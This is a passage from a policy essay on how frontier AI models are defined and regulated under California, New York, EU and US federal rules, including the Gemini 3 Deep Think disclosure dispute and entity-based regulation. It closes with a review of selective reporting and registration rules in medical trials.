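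A good argument for keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework is that company lawyers would press for fewer and vaguer promises if every ambitious promise could lead to a lawsuit. A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic experiment and aim higher than the legal minimum. The compliance framework still covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also covers cyberattacks, for which the July 2026 version of the voluntary policy has no separate threshold.

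But the arrangement also lets the company decide which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic could miss a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI could do the same with its Preparedness Framework, because it placed its Frontier Governance Framework under the law instead. Readers now have to find out which document contains a promise to know whether it is binding.

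SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could arguably sue a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly interpreted an ambiguous promise differently would probably be safe.

### What a federal law might change

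The federal proposals differ most clearly on whether the government could overrule a developer. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in a review that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also work with the companies it evaluates to develop tests that don't yet exist. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

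Congress has several proposals before it. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. It also lists H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the issues he raises. He wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, neither of which Executive Order 14409 provides.

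A federal law could also replace the state definitions. OpenAI's plan would write the state laws' main requirements into federal law and then override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override them quickly, while the tests and assessors that the federal system needs would take years to build. In the meantime, the state definitions would no longer apply and the federal one might not yet work.

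The existing arrangements compare as follows:

| Regime | Who writes the definition | Who applies it first | Who can overrule the result | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Governments, groups of companies or the developer | The developer | Nobody | What the developer chooses to publish |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Reports on models the developer treats as frontier |
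| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The legislature; a state office can write implementing rules | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Similar reports and a list of large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers; the Commission can adjust the threshold | Usually the developer | The Commission, then the EU courts | A list of models, which the Commission must publish |
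| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA | The director of the NSA, on Liu's reading | Nobody whom the order names | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |

### Who is best placed to decide

Developers know the most about their models, and before training begins only they have the plans, so any workable system has to include them. They also have the most to gain from a classification that suits them. That conflict of interest is tolerable if a company has to submit its classification to someone who can reject it, as in the EU, but much less so if the company can keep it to itself, as in California.

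Legislatures work more openly than the other candidates. Anyone can read how SB 53 changed and which organisations supported or opposed it. The same record shows that companies can influence a definition before they have to apply it. Anthropic backed the bill, while industry groups opposed it or asked for amendments. Legislators can decide what a definition is for and who may challenge the result, but they are too slow to keep adjusting a numerical threshold.

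Agencies can move faster. The executive order gave officials 60 days to set a threshold, and within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic could no longer offer its two best models. Agencies' expertise varies by agency and subject. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but its threshold does not cover biological weapons. New York has given the job to a financial regulator, which has experience supervising powerful companies but will probably need to hire people who understand how developers train models.

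Government agencies have conflicts of interest too. Three days after the executive order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA may therefore be judging models that it also wants to use. Conner also raises a political conflict. When the administration imposed the export controls, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. A published standard would have made it easier to test whether the controls were retaliation, which the court fight alone doesn't prove.

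Independent experts don't sell models or share a government's reasons for wanting them, but they usually lack access and authority. Epoch AI can publish estimates of training compute but cannot inspect a developer's logs, and the EU's scientific panel can issue alerts but cannot designate a model. Creating a private industry of assessors would take time and money, and might bring back the conflict of interest if developers paid the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

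Under the most sensible division of labour, the developer classifies its model early and must give reasons, an agency can reverse the decision, and outside experts can prompt a review. EU law includes most of these elements. But the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it will need enough technical staff to disagree with a developer that knows the model far better.

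## New models, updated versions and whole companies

To decide whether a model is frontier, someone must first decide what counts as one model. Developers usually keep working on a model after releasing it. They train it further, give it more time for each answer, connect it to new tools, and sell the result under the old name or a new one. The developer's choice of name can affect whether the product gets new safety tests or relies on tests of an earlier version.

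### Five things a developer might call a model

In the simplest sense, a new model comes from a new pre-training run, the long first stage of training on very broad data. A fine-tuned version is an existing model with parameters adjusted by further training. A mode that uses more computing per answer may leave the parameters unchanged and let the model reason for longer or try several solutions at once. A preview is a release that the developer describes as unfinished, although the public may be able to use it like any other product. Some models are never released, and only the company's staff use them.

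These categories overlap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a mode that involved extra reinforcement learning, so customers can't assume that a mode is the old model with more time to think. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’* noted that Google had never used a ".1" before and had called its previous mid-generation updates ".5". Google advertised the ".1" update as more than doubling the model's reasoning performance.

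California's SB 53 treats the five cases differently, assuming that the model is above the law's compute threshold:

| What the developer has | Does SB 53 require a public report? |
|---|---|
| A new model | Yes, by the time of release |
| A fine-tuned version | Only if it is "substantially modified" |
| A mode with more computing per answer | Unclear, for the same reason |
| A preview | Yes, unless outsiders get it mainly to develop or evaluate it |
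| A model for internal use only | No, but large developers send the state confidential risk summaries |

The law does not define "substantially modified". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified versions, but they do not need a framework and so do not have to explain how they decide.

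A company might also try to use the exception for evaluation by arguing that it offers a public preview mainly to collect feedback. That argument would be weak if millions of people were using the preview for ordinary work, but the law contains no test for a release's primary purpose.

### What the rules count as a significant change

The EU treats the original developer differently from other companies that modify its model. The European Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the developer can't avoid its duties by renaming an update. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, quotes the Commission's guidance that the developer must assess risks throughout the model's life.

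Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the earlier example of a model trained with 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold for a whole model and far more than a company needs to remove a model's safeguards.

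The leading developers mostly use qualitative criteria to decide when an updated model needs a new risk assessment. Google's September 2025 framework required a further assessment if a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In April 2026, Google added the condition that it must also believe the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google can now skip a full assessment of an update it agrees is much more capable if it thinks its earlier reasoning still holds. It may run lighter tests to check, but the new wording does not require them.

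OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under SB 53 but does not use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage concerns models covered by EU law. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a new use of the model in its products, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

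Neither Google nor OpenAI puts a number on "material", but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did before its 2026 rewrite. The earlier version called for a comprehensive assessment when tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also contained the six-month rule that *Silent Revision* found missing from the later version.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think update

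A dispute in February 2026 was about what Google's older wording required. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Deep Think, a mode for harder problems, raised the score to 45.1% at about 100 times the cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Google announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get this first version of Deep Think before subscribers did.

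On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think under the same name. The scores below come from a later Google DeepMind product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 2512 | 3455 |
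| Questions about text and images (MMMU-Pro) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives methods and results for benchmarks like these but contains no safety results. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher, writing for the group, reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was "safe to launch".

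The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, described Google's corrected position slightly differently. Google did not think the increase in capability triggered its framework's requirements, but had done extra testing anyway and would share the results shortly.

On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the company called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, and that users had apparently had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

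Google's own pages confirm much of this. The product page now calls the February version "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think" and describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The spokesperson's first answer was at best misleading, if Gallagher reported it accurately. Her description of the model as "entirely new" is more doubtful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for architecture and training data. Under the definition Google added to its framework in April, two versions are the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro may well meet that definition.

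That would not have excused Google from testing the update, because the rule in force applied to later versions of the same model. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6%, or even from the earlier Deep Think's 45.1%, is hard to exclude from "a material increase in performance". Google could point out that the MMMU-Pro score barely moved, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports only a modest difference on the general index, with 156 for the new model and 153 for Gemini 3 Pro. But Google itself called the release "a major update" in its launch post for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

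The eventual safety results were mostly reassuring. Google reported a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think, in which the model reached none of Google's critical levels. On a set of AI research tasks, the model scored 1.27 against Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04, where 1 roughly matches a human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had consistently solved. It remained below Google's alert thresholds in both areas. In cybersecurity, it passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

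The card dates these results only to February 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evaluation Google had finished by 12 February. The evidence is therefore stronger for late disclosure and a misleading explanation than for the claim that Google released the update untested.

Google had handled an earlier version of Deep Think differently. In August 2025, it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card and a full safety review, citing exceptional differences from its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

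### When extra computing matters

While people still thought that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computing, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics had overlooked the fact that anyone could already build software to make an existing model use more computing on each question and get better results. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he suggested that developers measure what a model can do at a stated budget, such as $1,000. A new mode would then add little risk, because the original tests would already have covered it.

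Thezvi replied that packaging matters too, because spending $1,000 usefully on one question takes skill, and a product that does it automatically lets people without that skill do the same. If the developer's method is no better than what outsiders can build, the company should have tested the original model with it, but a better method needs tests of its own.

Deep Think is a poor example for either side. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without the mode, at $0.96 a puzzle, so about 46 of the 53.5 points Deep Think gained over Gemini 3 Pro came with the updated model. When Google accounted for computing costs, it found that Deep Think did considerably worse than the plain model in cybersecurity. Brown's proposal is still good for modes that only add computing, provided the developer publishes the computing budget it used.

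### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "experimental" release

A year earlier, Google had also delayed safety information because of a label. On 25 March 2025, it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public for free without publishing any safety results. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

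A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out internal development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that a report was "forthcoming". Google first gave Fortune that statement on 2 April, and a week later the report had still not appeared. Google published the first model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. A later update mentioned outside testers without naming them.

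In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to the missing information about who had tested the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It told *Time* that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and several outside experts, but that the institute had received it only after the public release.

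The reply addresses only part of the complaint. The Seoul commitments don't require a company to give a government institute early access, but under them it should explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Google gave that explanation five months after the release, when politicians and journalists pressed for it.

"Experimental" describes how finished a developer thinks its product is, not how many people can use it or what they can do with it. Google's April 2026 framework more sensibly exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the company's governance staff find the remaining risk acceptable. A free public release would not fit that description. Google also released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview and published its model card the same day, so such a label need not delay disclosure.

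### Five updates that add up

Even an honest developer with a numerical rule for retesting can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose a company fully tests version 1.0 of a model, which scores 50 on the company's internal capability scale. Its policy requires a new full test after a gain of 10 points or more. The company then releases five updates. All the figures are invented.

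| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 57 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.3 | 61 | 4 | 11, so the company runs a full test |
| 1.4 | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 68 | 4 | 7 |

If the company compares each update with the one before, no gain reaches 10 points, so it never runs another full test. By version 1.5, it is selling a model 18 points above the one it tested. If it instead compares each update with the last fully tested version, the third update, version 1.3, triggers a test and becomes the new baseline. Version 1.5 is only 7 points above that baseline. However many updates the company makes, it can't release one that is 10 or more points above the last fully tested version without testing again.

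Google's April 2026 wording measures changes from the last version that received a full capability assessment, so gains from successive updates are counted together. The September 2025 wording did not name a baseline. But Google's second condition weakens this protection, because the company can recognise that the gains have added up and still judge that its safety reasoning holds.

If the company's score is an average of five abilities, it can obscure a large change in one of them, since a 15-point jump in hacking alone raises the average by only 3 points. To catch such a jump, the company would have to track each dangerous ability separately, under the same test settings each time. Assessing models on a regular schedule also helps, because it catches changes that the chosen tests miss. METR's template combines the two approaches. It includes light tests after each stage of further training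 and before the model gets new tools, and a full assessment of the most capable models every six months, with exceptions much like OpenAI's.

### Regulating the company

These disputes would matter less if a developer's duties did not depend on which of its products counted as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should be triggered by features of the company. Their argument rests on five premises:

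1. Training compute, the usual trigger, is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and it probably stayed below 10^26 operations.
2. Dangerous abilities make a poor trigger too. Experts still disagree about how to measure them, and a company that would come under the law by discovering a danger has a reason not to look.
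3. Nobody can draw a workable line between an old model and a new one. A strict rule would demand a report after every small adjustment, while a general one could easily miss changes that matter.
4. Some serious risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together.
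5. The leading companies change much more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to revise the definition less often.

They conclude that the law should apply to large developers and cover all their risky activities together, as financial regulation often does with banks. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

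A covered company might report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, including those still in training. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. It would not matter whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a mode.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme would have helped with Deep Think. Google would have been covered whichever model the mode was running on, so the spokesperson's first answer would not have mattered. But someone, probably a Google employee, would still have had to decide whether the update was a substantial gain, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new abilities remain hard to measure.

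They consider two objections. The first is that a developer could divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They take more seriously the second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below any spending limit. They think the leading companies would still need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

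A spending limit has practical problems too. It would exclude a company that built a leading model cheaply and include one that spent heavily on mediocre models. Private companies don't generally publish their research budgets, so outsiders might find total spending as hard to check as training compute. An agency with access to audited accounts could check it more easily, but would still have to decide which salaries and chips count as general-purpose AI research.

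Other approaches are hybrids, in which a single qualifying model brings the whole company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly proposed a US standards body for "frontier labs", meaning any company whose model meets certain technical benchmarks. SB 53 is already partly a hybrid. One model above the compute threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and large frontier developers have company-wide duties on security, governance and internal use. But the law requires a public report on a release only if it is a new or substantially modified frontier model. If the reporting duty also depended on the company's status, OpenAI would have had to report on GPT-4.1 whether or not it considered the model frontier.

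## Selective reporting in medicine

A developer that chooses which version of a model to test and which rivals to compare it with can mislead readers without publishing any false figures. Medical researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades. They can measure it unusually well because drug companies have to give regulators many results that never appear in a journal.

Selective reporting means publishing some of the results obtained, or some of the comparisons made, because of how they came out. In medicine it takes four main forms:

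| Form | How it works |
|---|---|
| Unpublished studies | Researchers run several trials and publish the ones that went well |
| Switched outcomes | They measure several things and present whichever improved as the main result |
| Favourable comparators | They test a drug against a rival, or a dose of a rival, that it is likely to beat |
| Favourable analyses | They can analyse the same data in several ways and report the most flattering one |

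Choosing a favourable comparator fits the definition of selective reporting only loosely, because researchers do it before they have any results. But it has the same effect on readers, who see the treatment do better and don't see the fairer comparison in which it might have done worse.

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for unpublished studies. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case as journals filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by luck. Under the usual statistical standard, a trial of a useless drug has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. If 20 teams test the drug, on average one will see such a difference, and if only that team publishes, readers will think the drug has an effect.

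The same arithmetic applies within a single trial. If a team measures 13 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant difference by luck is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a team that can choose its main outcome after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding something to report.

### Antidepressant trials in the file drawer

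A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the relevant trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and report the results using those methods. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to find out what was missing from the journals. They searched for an article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. When they found none, they asked the company whether one existed, by certified letter if necessary.

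| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive.

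The journals also gave doctors reason to think the drugs were stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured strength by effect size, the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, an increase of 32%. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it averaged 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the way the articles presented their results accounts for the other 0.04. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's complete data.

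The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so small size doesn't explain why they weren't published. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit them or journals had rejected them. But rejection can't explain the 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Nine left out the disappointing result on the main outcome, and two put a better result ahead of it.

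In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, six never appeared in journals and seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs.

The other two negative trials are an example of a favourable analysis. Neither had found a significant benefit, but a single article combined them and reported that the drug worked. The article also used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials would not have produced a significant result by itself. Both methods of handling dropouts are legitimate, so readers need to know which one the researchers had planned to use. The article gave the disappointing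 results of the individual trials, but they began on the fifth page of the results section and were not in the abstract.

Journal articles inflated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had no reporting problems. With only four drugs in the sample, the practices of one or two companies could explain much of the improvement. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials are probably harder for a company to leave unpublished.

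### Outcomes that changed before publication

To detect a switched outcome, someone has to know what the researchers originally planned to measure. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) got trial protocols, which are detailed advance plans, from two Danish research ethics committees. They compared the protocols of trials approved in 1994 and 1995 with the published articles. In 62% of the 102 trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main thing a trial sets out to measure. The switches were biased, because they depended on which differences had turned out to be statistically significant.

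Some researchers admit to selective reporting. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* combined a review of articles with a survey of their authors. The most common reasons they gave for omitting a measure of benefit included lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance. Lack of space can be an honest reason, but it doesn't explain why the omitted results were more often nonsignificant.

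*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct switched outcomes once told about them. The researchers took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and checked each against its protocol, or against its entry in a public register if they could not find a protocol. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting checklist that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any later change. The researchers counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trialists had declared the change.

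Authors correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
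| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, as online comments |

The two journals with the best records on primary outcomes rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days, by which time many doctors would already have read the original article.

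Editors' replies help explain the poor results. The *New England Journal* told the team that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect a study's main results. Several editors seemed not to know that CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they say so. In a companion paper on the trial authors' replies, Goldacre and colleagues found similar misunderstandings, including the belief that researchers could specify outcomes after a trial had begun.

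The project's figure of 58 trials out of 67, or 87%, counts trials with any discrepancy in outcome reporting, whether or not it biased the results. The team did not judge motives or ask whether each change flattered the treatment, and a missing secondary outcome may be harmless. By a narrower count, 13 of the 67 trials had at least one primary outcome that was not reported as primary. The team also cites a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median study found a discrepancy in primary outcomes in 31% of trials. In the eight studies that checked the effect on statistical significance, the switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

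Checking trials for selective reporting is possible but slow. Each trial took the team between one and seven hours. A protocol from before the trial was publicly available for only 29 of the 67. But the checks were accurate. The team put its working online, so trial authors and editors could dispute every judgement, and it knew of only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### How a sponsor's drug comes out ahead

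By the early 2000s, drug companies had published many trials comparing their newer antipsychotics with one another. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug for 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions when different companies had paid for them.

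Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see how this could happen without false data. The most obvious opportunity was the rival's dose, since too much of a drug makes it look unpleasant to take and too little makes it look weak. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders without more benefit. Competitors' trials still allowed up to 10 or 12 milligrams, while risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 in some of its own. Trials often capped olanzapine, by contrast, at 15 milligrams, although Heres and colleagues regarded 20 as the most effective dose.

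How quickly doctors raise the dose also matters. Patients can start some drugs at the full dose, but they have to start others at a low dose and increase it in steps. In a trial that lasts only a few weeks, a drug that needs a gradual increase has less time to work at its full dose.

A sponsor can also gain an advantage through the choice of patients. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, so some patients in those trials might already have tried it without success. If the researchers did not exclude these patients, they were partly testing risperidone on people it was known not to help. They seldom explained in their reports how they had handled this problem.

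Some trials used a generous standard for success. They were designed to show only that the sponsor's drug was about as good as its rival, and just over 60% of the rival's effect would have been enough. Other trials reported a significant advantage among patients with complete data, although an analysis of all patients had found none.

Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result. Companies could also have contributed to the pattern by not publishing trials that their drugs lost. And a company may pay for a comparison because it has good scientific reasons to expect its drug to win. But that last explanation can't account for cases where each of two drugs beat the other in different trials, because at least one of those results must depend on something other than which drug is better.

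### Registration, reporting laws and checklists

The main remedy for switched outcomes is preregistration, a public, dated record of what researchers will measure and compare, made before they know the results. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. The requirement took effect in 2005, and according to Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months that year. The editors could change researchers' behaviour without a new law because researchers needed the journals.

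The editors have not applied the rule consistently. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially support it still publish a substantial number of trials registered late or not at all.

The FDA Amendments Act, which the US Congress passed in 2007, requires the organisation responsible for certain trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. This duty applies whether or not a journal publishes the study. People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until the government settled the question with detailed rules that took effect in 2017. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

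Checklists such as CONSORT, which 585 journals endorse, apply when authors write up their results. Under a newer approach, Registered Reports, a journal reviews the plan for a study and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the researchers begin, so the results can't influence that decision. More than 300 journals in various fields offered this by late 2021, though the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

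None of these measures does much about an unfair comparator. A company can register a trial that tests a rival's drug at the wrong dose, run it as planned and report every result. Registration makes the choice of dose visible early, but an expert still has to object to it.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If preregistration stops researchers from picking a flattering outcome afterwards, successful trials should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found such a decline among 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that a US government institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%).

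A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and registration is a plausible cause, since ClinicalTrials.gov opened in the year that divides the two groups. But ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which left new treatments less room to add a benefit, and earlier researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Registration went from rare to routine over the same period, so comparing registered with unregistered trials largely means comparing new trials with old ones.

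A better test would be to find the older trials' original plans and check whether their successes were on the outcomes the researchers first chose. If most were, registration could explain little of the decline. Turner and colleagues face the same difficulty with antidepressants. They think it reasonable to credit the new rules with a major part of the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have led to much of it anyway.

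### A law with almost no penalties

The 2007 law has clear deadlines, so compliance is easier to measure than the law's effect on bias. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register repeatedly and identified 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. The organisations responsible had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

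Companies hiding failures don't account for all the missing results. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) cites lawyers at Hogan Lovells who said that some organisations don't know they must report or forget the deadline. But companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported, which fits deliberate withholding better than forgetfulness.

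More recent figures suggest only modest progress. The FDA (2026) found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law. DeVito and colleagues' comparable figure for 2019 was 36.2%. The two figures may cover different sets of trials, though, and the law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not disclose what period it examined. In Europe, which has a similar deadline, sponsors had posted 48% of results on time, and the European Medicines Agency was introducing new enforcement measures, Pkhakadze (2026) reported in *Key Finding* in November.

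The FDA can seek large fines for noncompliance, but in April 2026 Al-Faruque found no sign that it had fined anyone in the previous five years. The agency first sends a private or public warning, then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the organisation does not correct the problem within 30 days, the agency can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year for a single trial. Turner and colleagues estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion by 2022.

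The FDA has preferred reminders to formal action. On 30 March 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. By July, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reported that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

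The few formal notices do seem to get attention, as the FDA's page shows a response letter in six of the eight cases. But this doesn't establish that wider use would work equally well, because the FDA may have chosen cases it expected to win.

Outsiders have taken over part of the job of identifying overdue trials. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a public website that names these trials and ranks sponsors, and it was still updating the data in November 2026. It can do this because the law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a sponsor can't excuse an apparently overdue trial by saying it entered the wrong completion date.

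### Which remedies have evidence behind them

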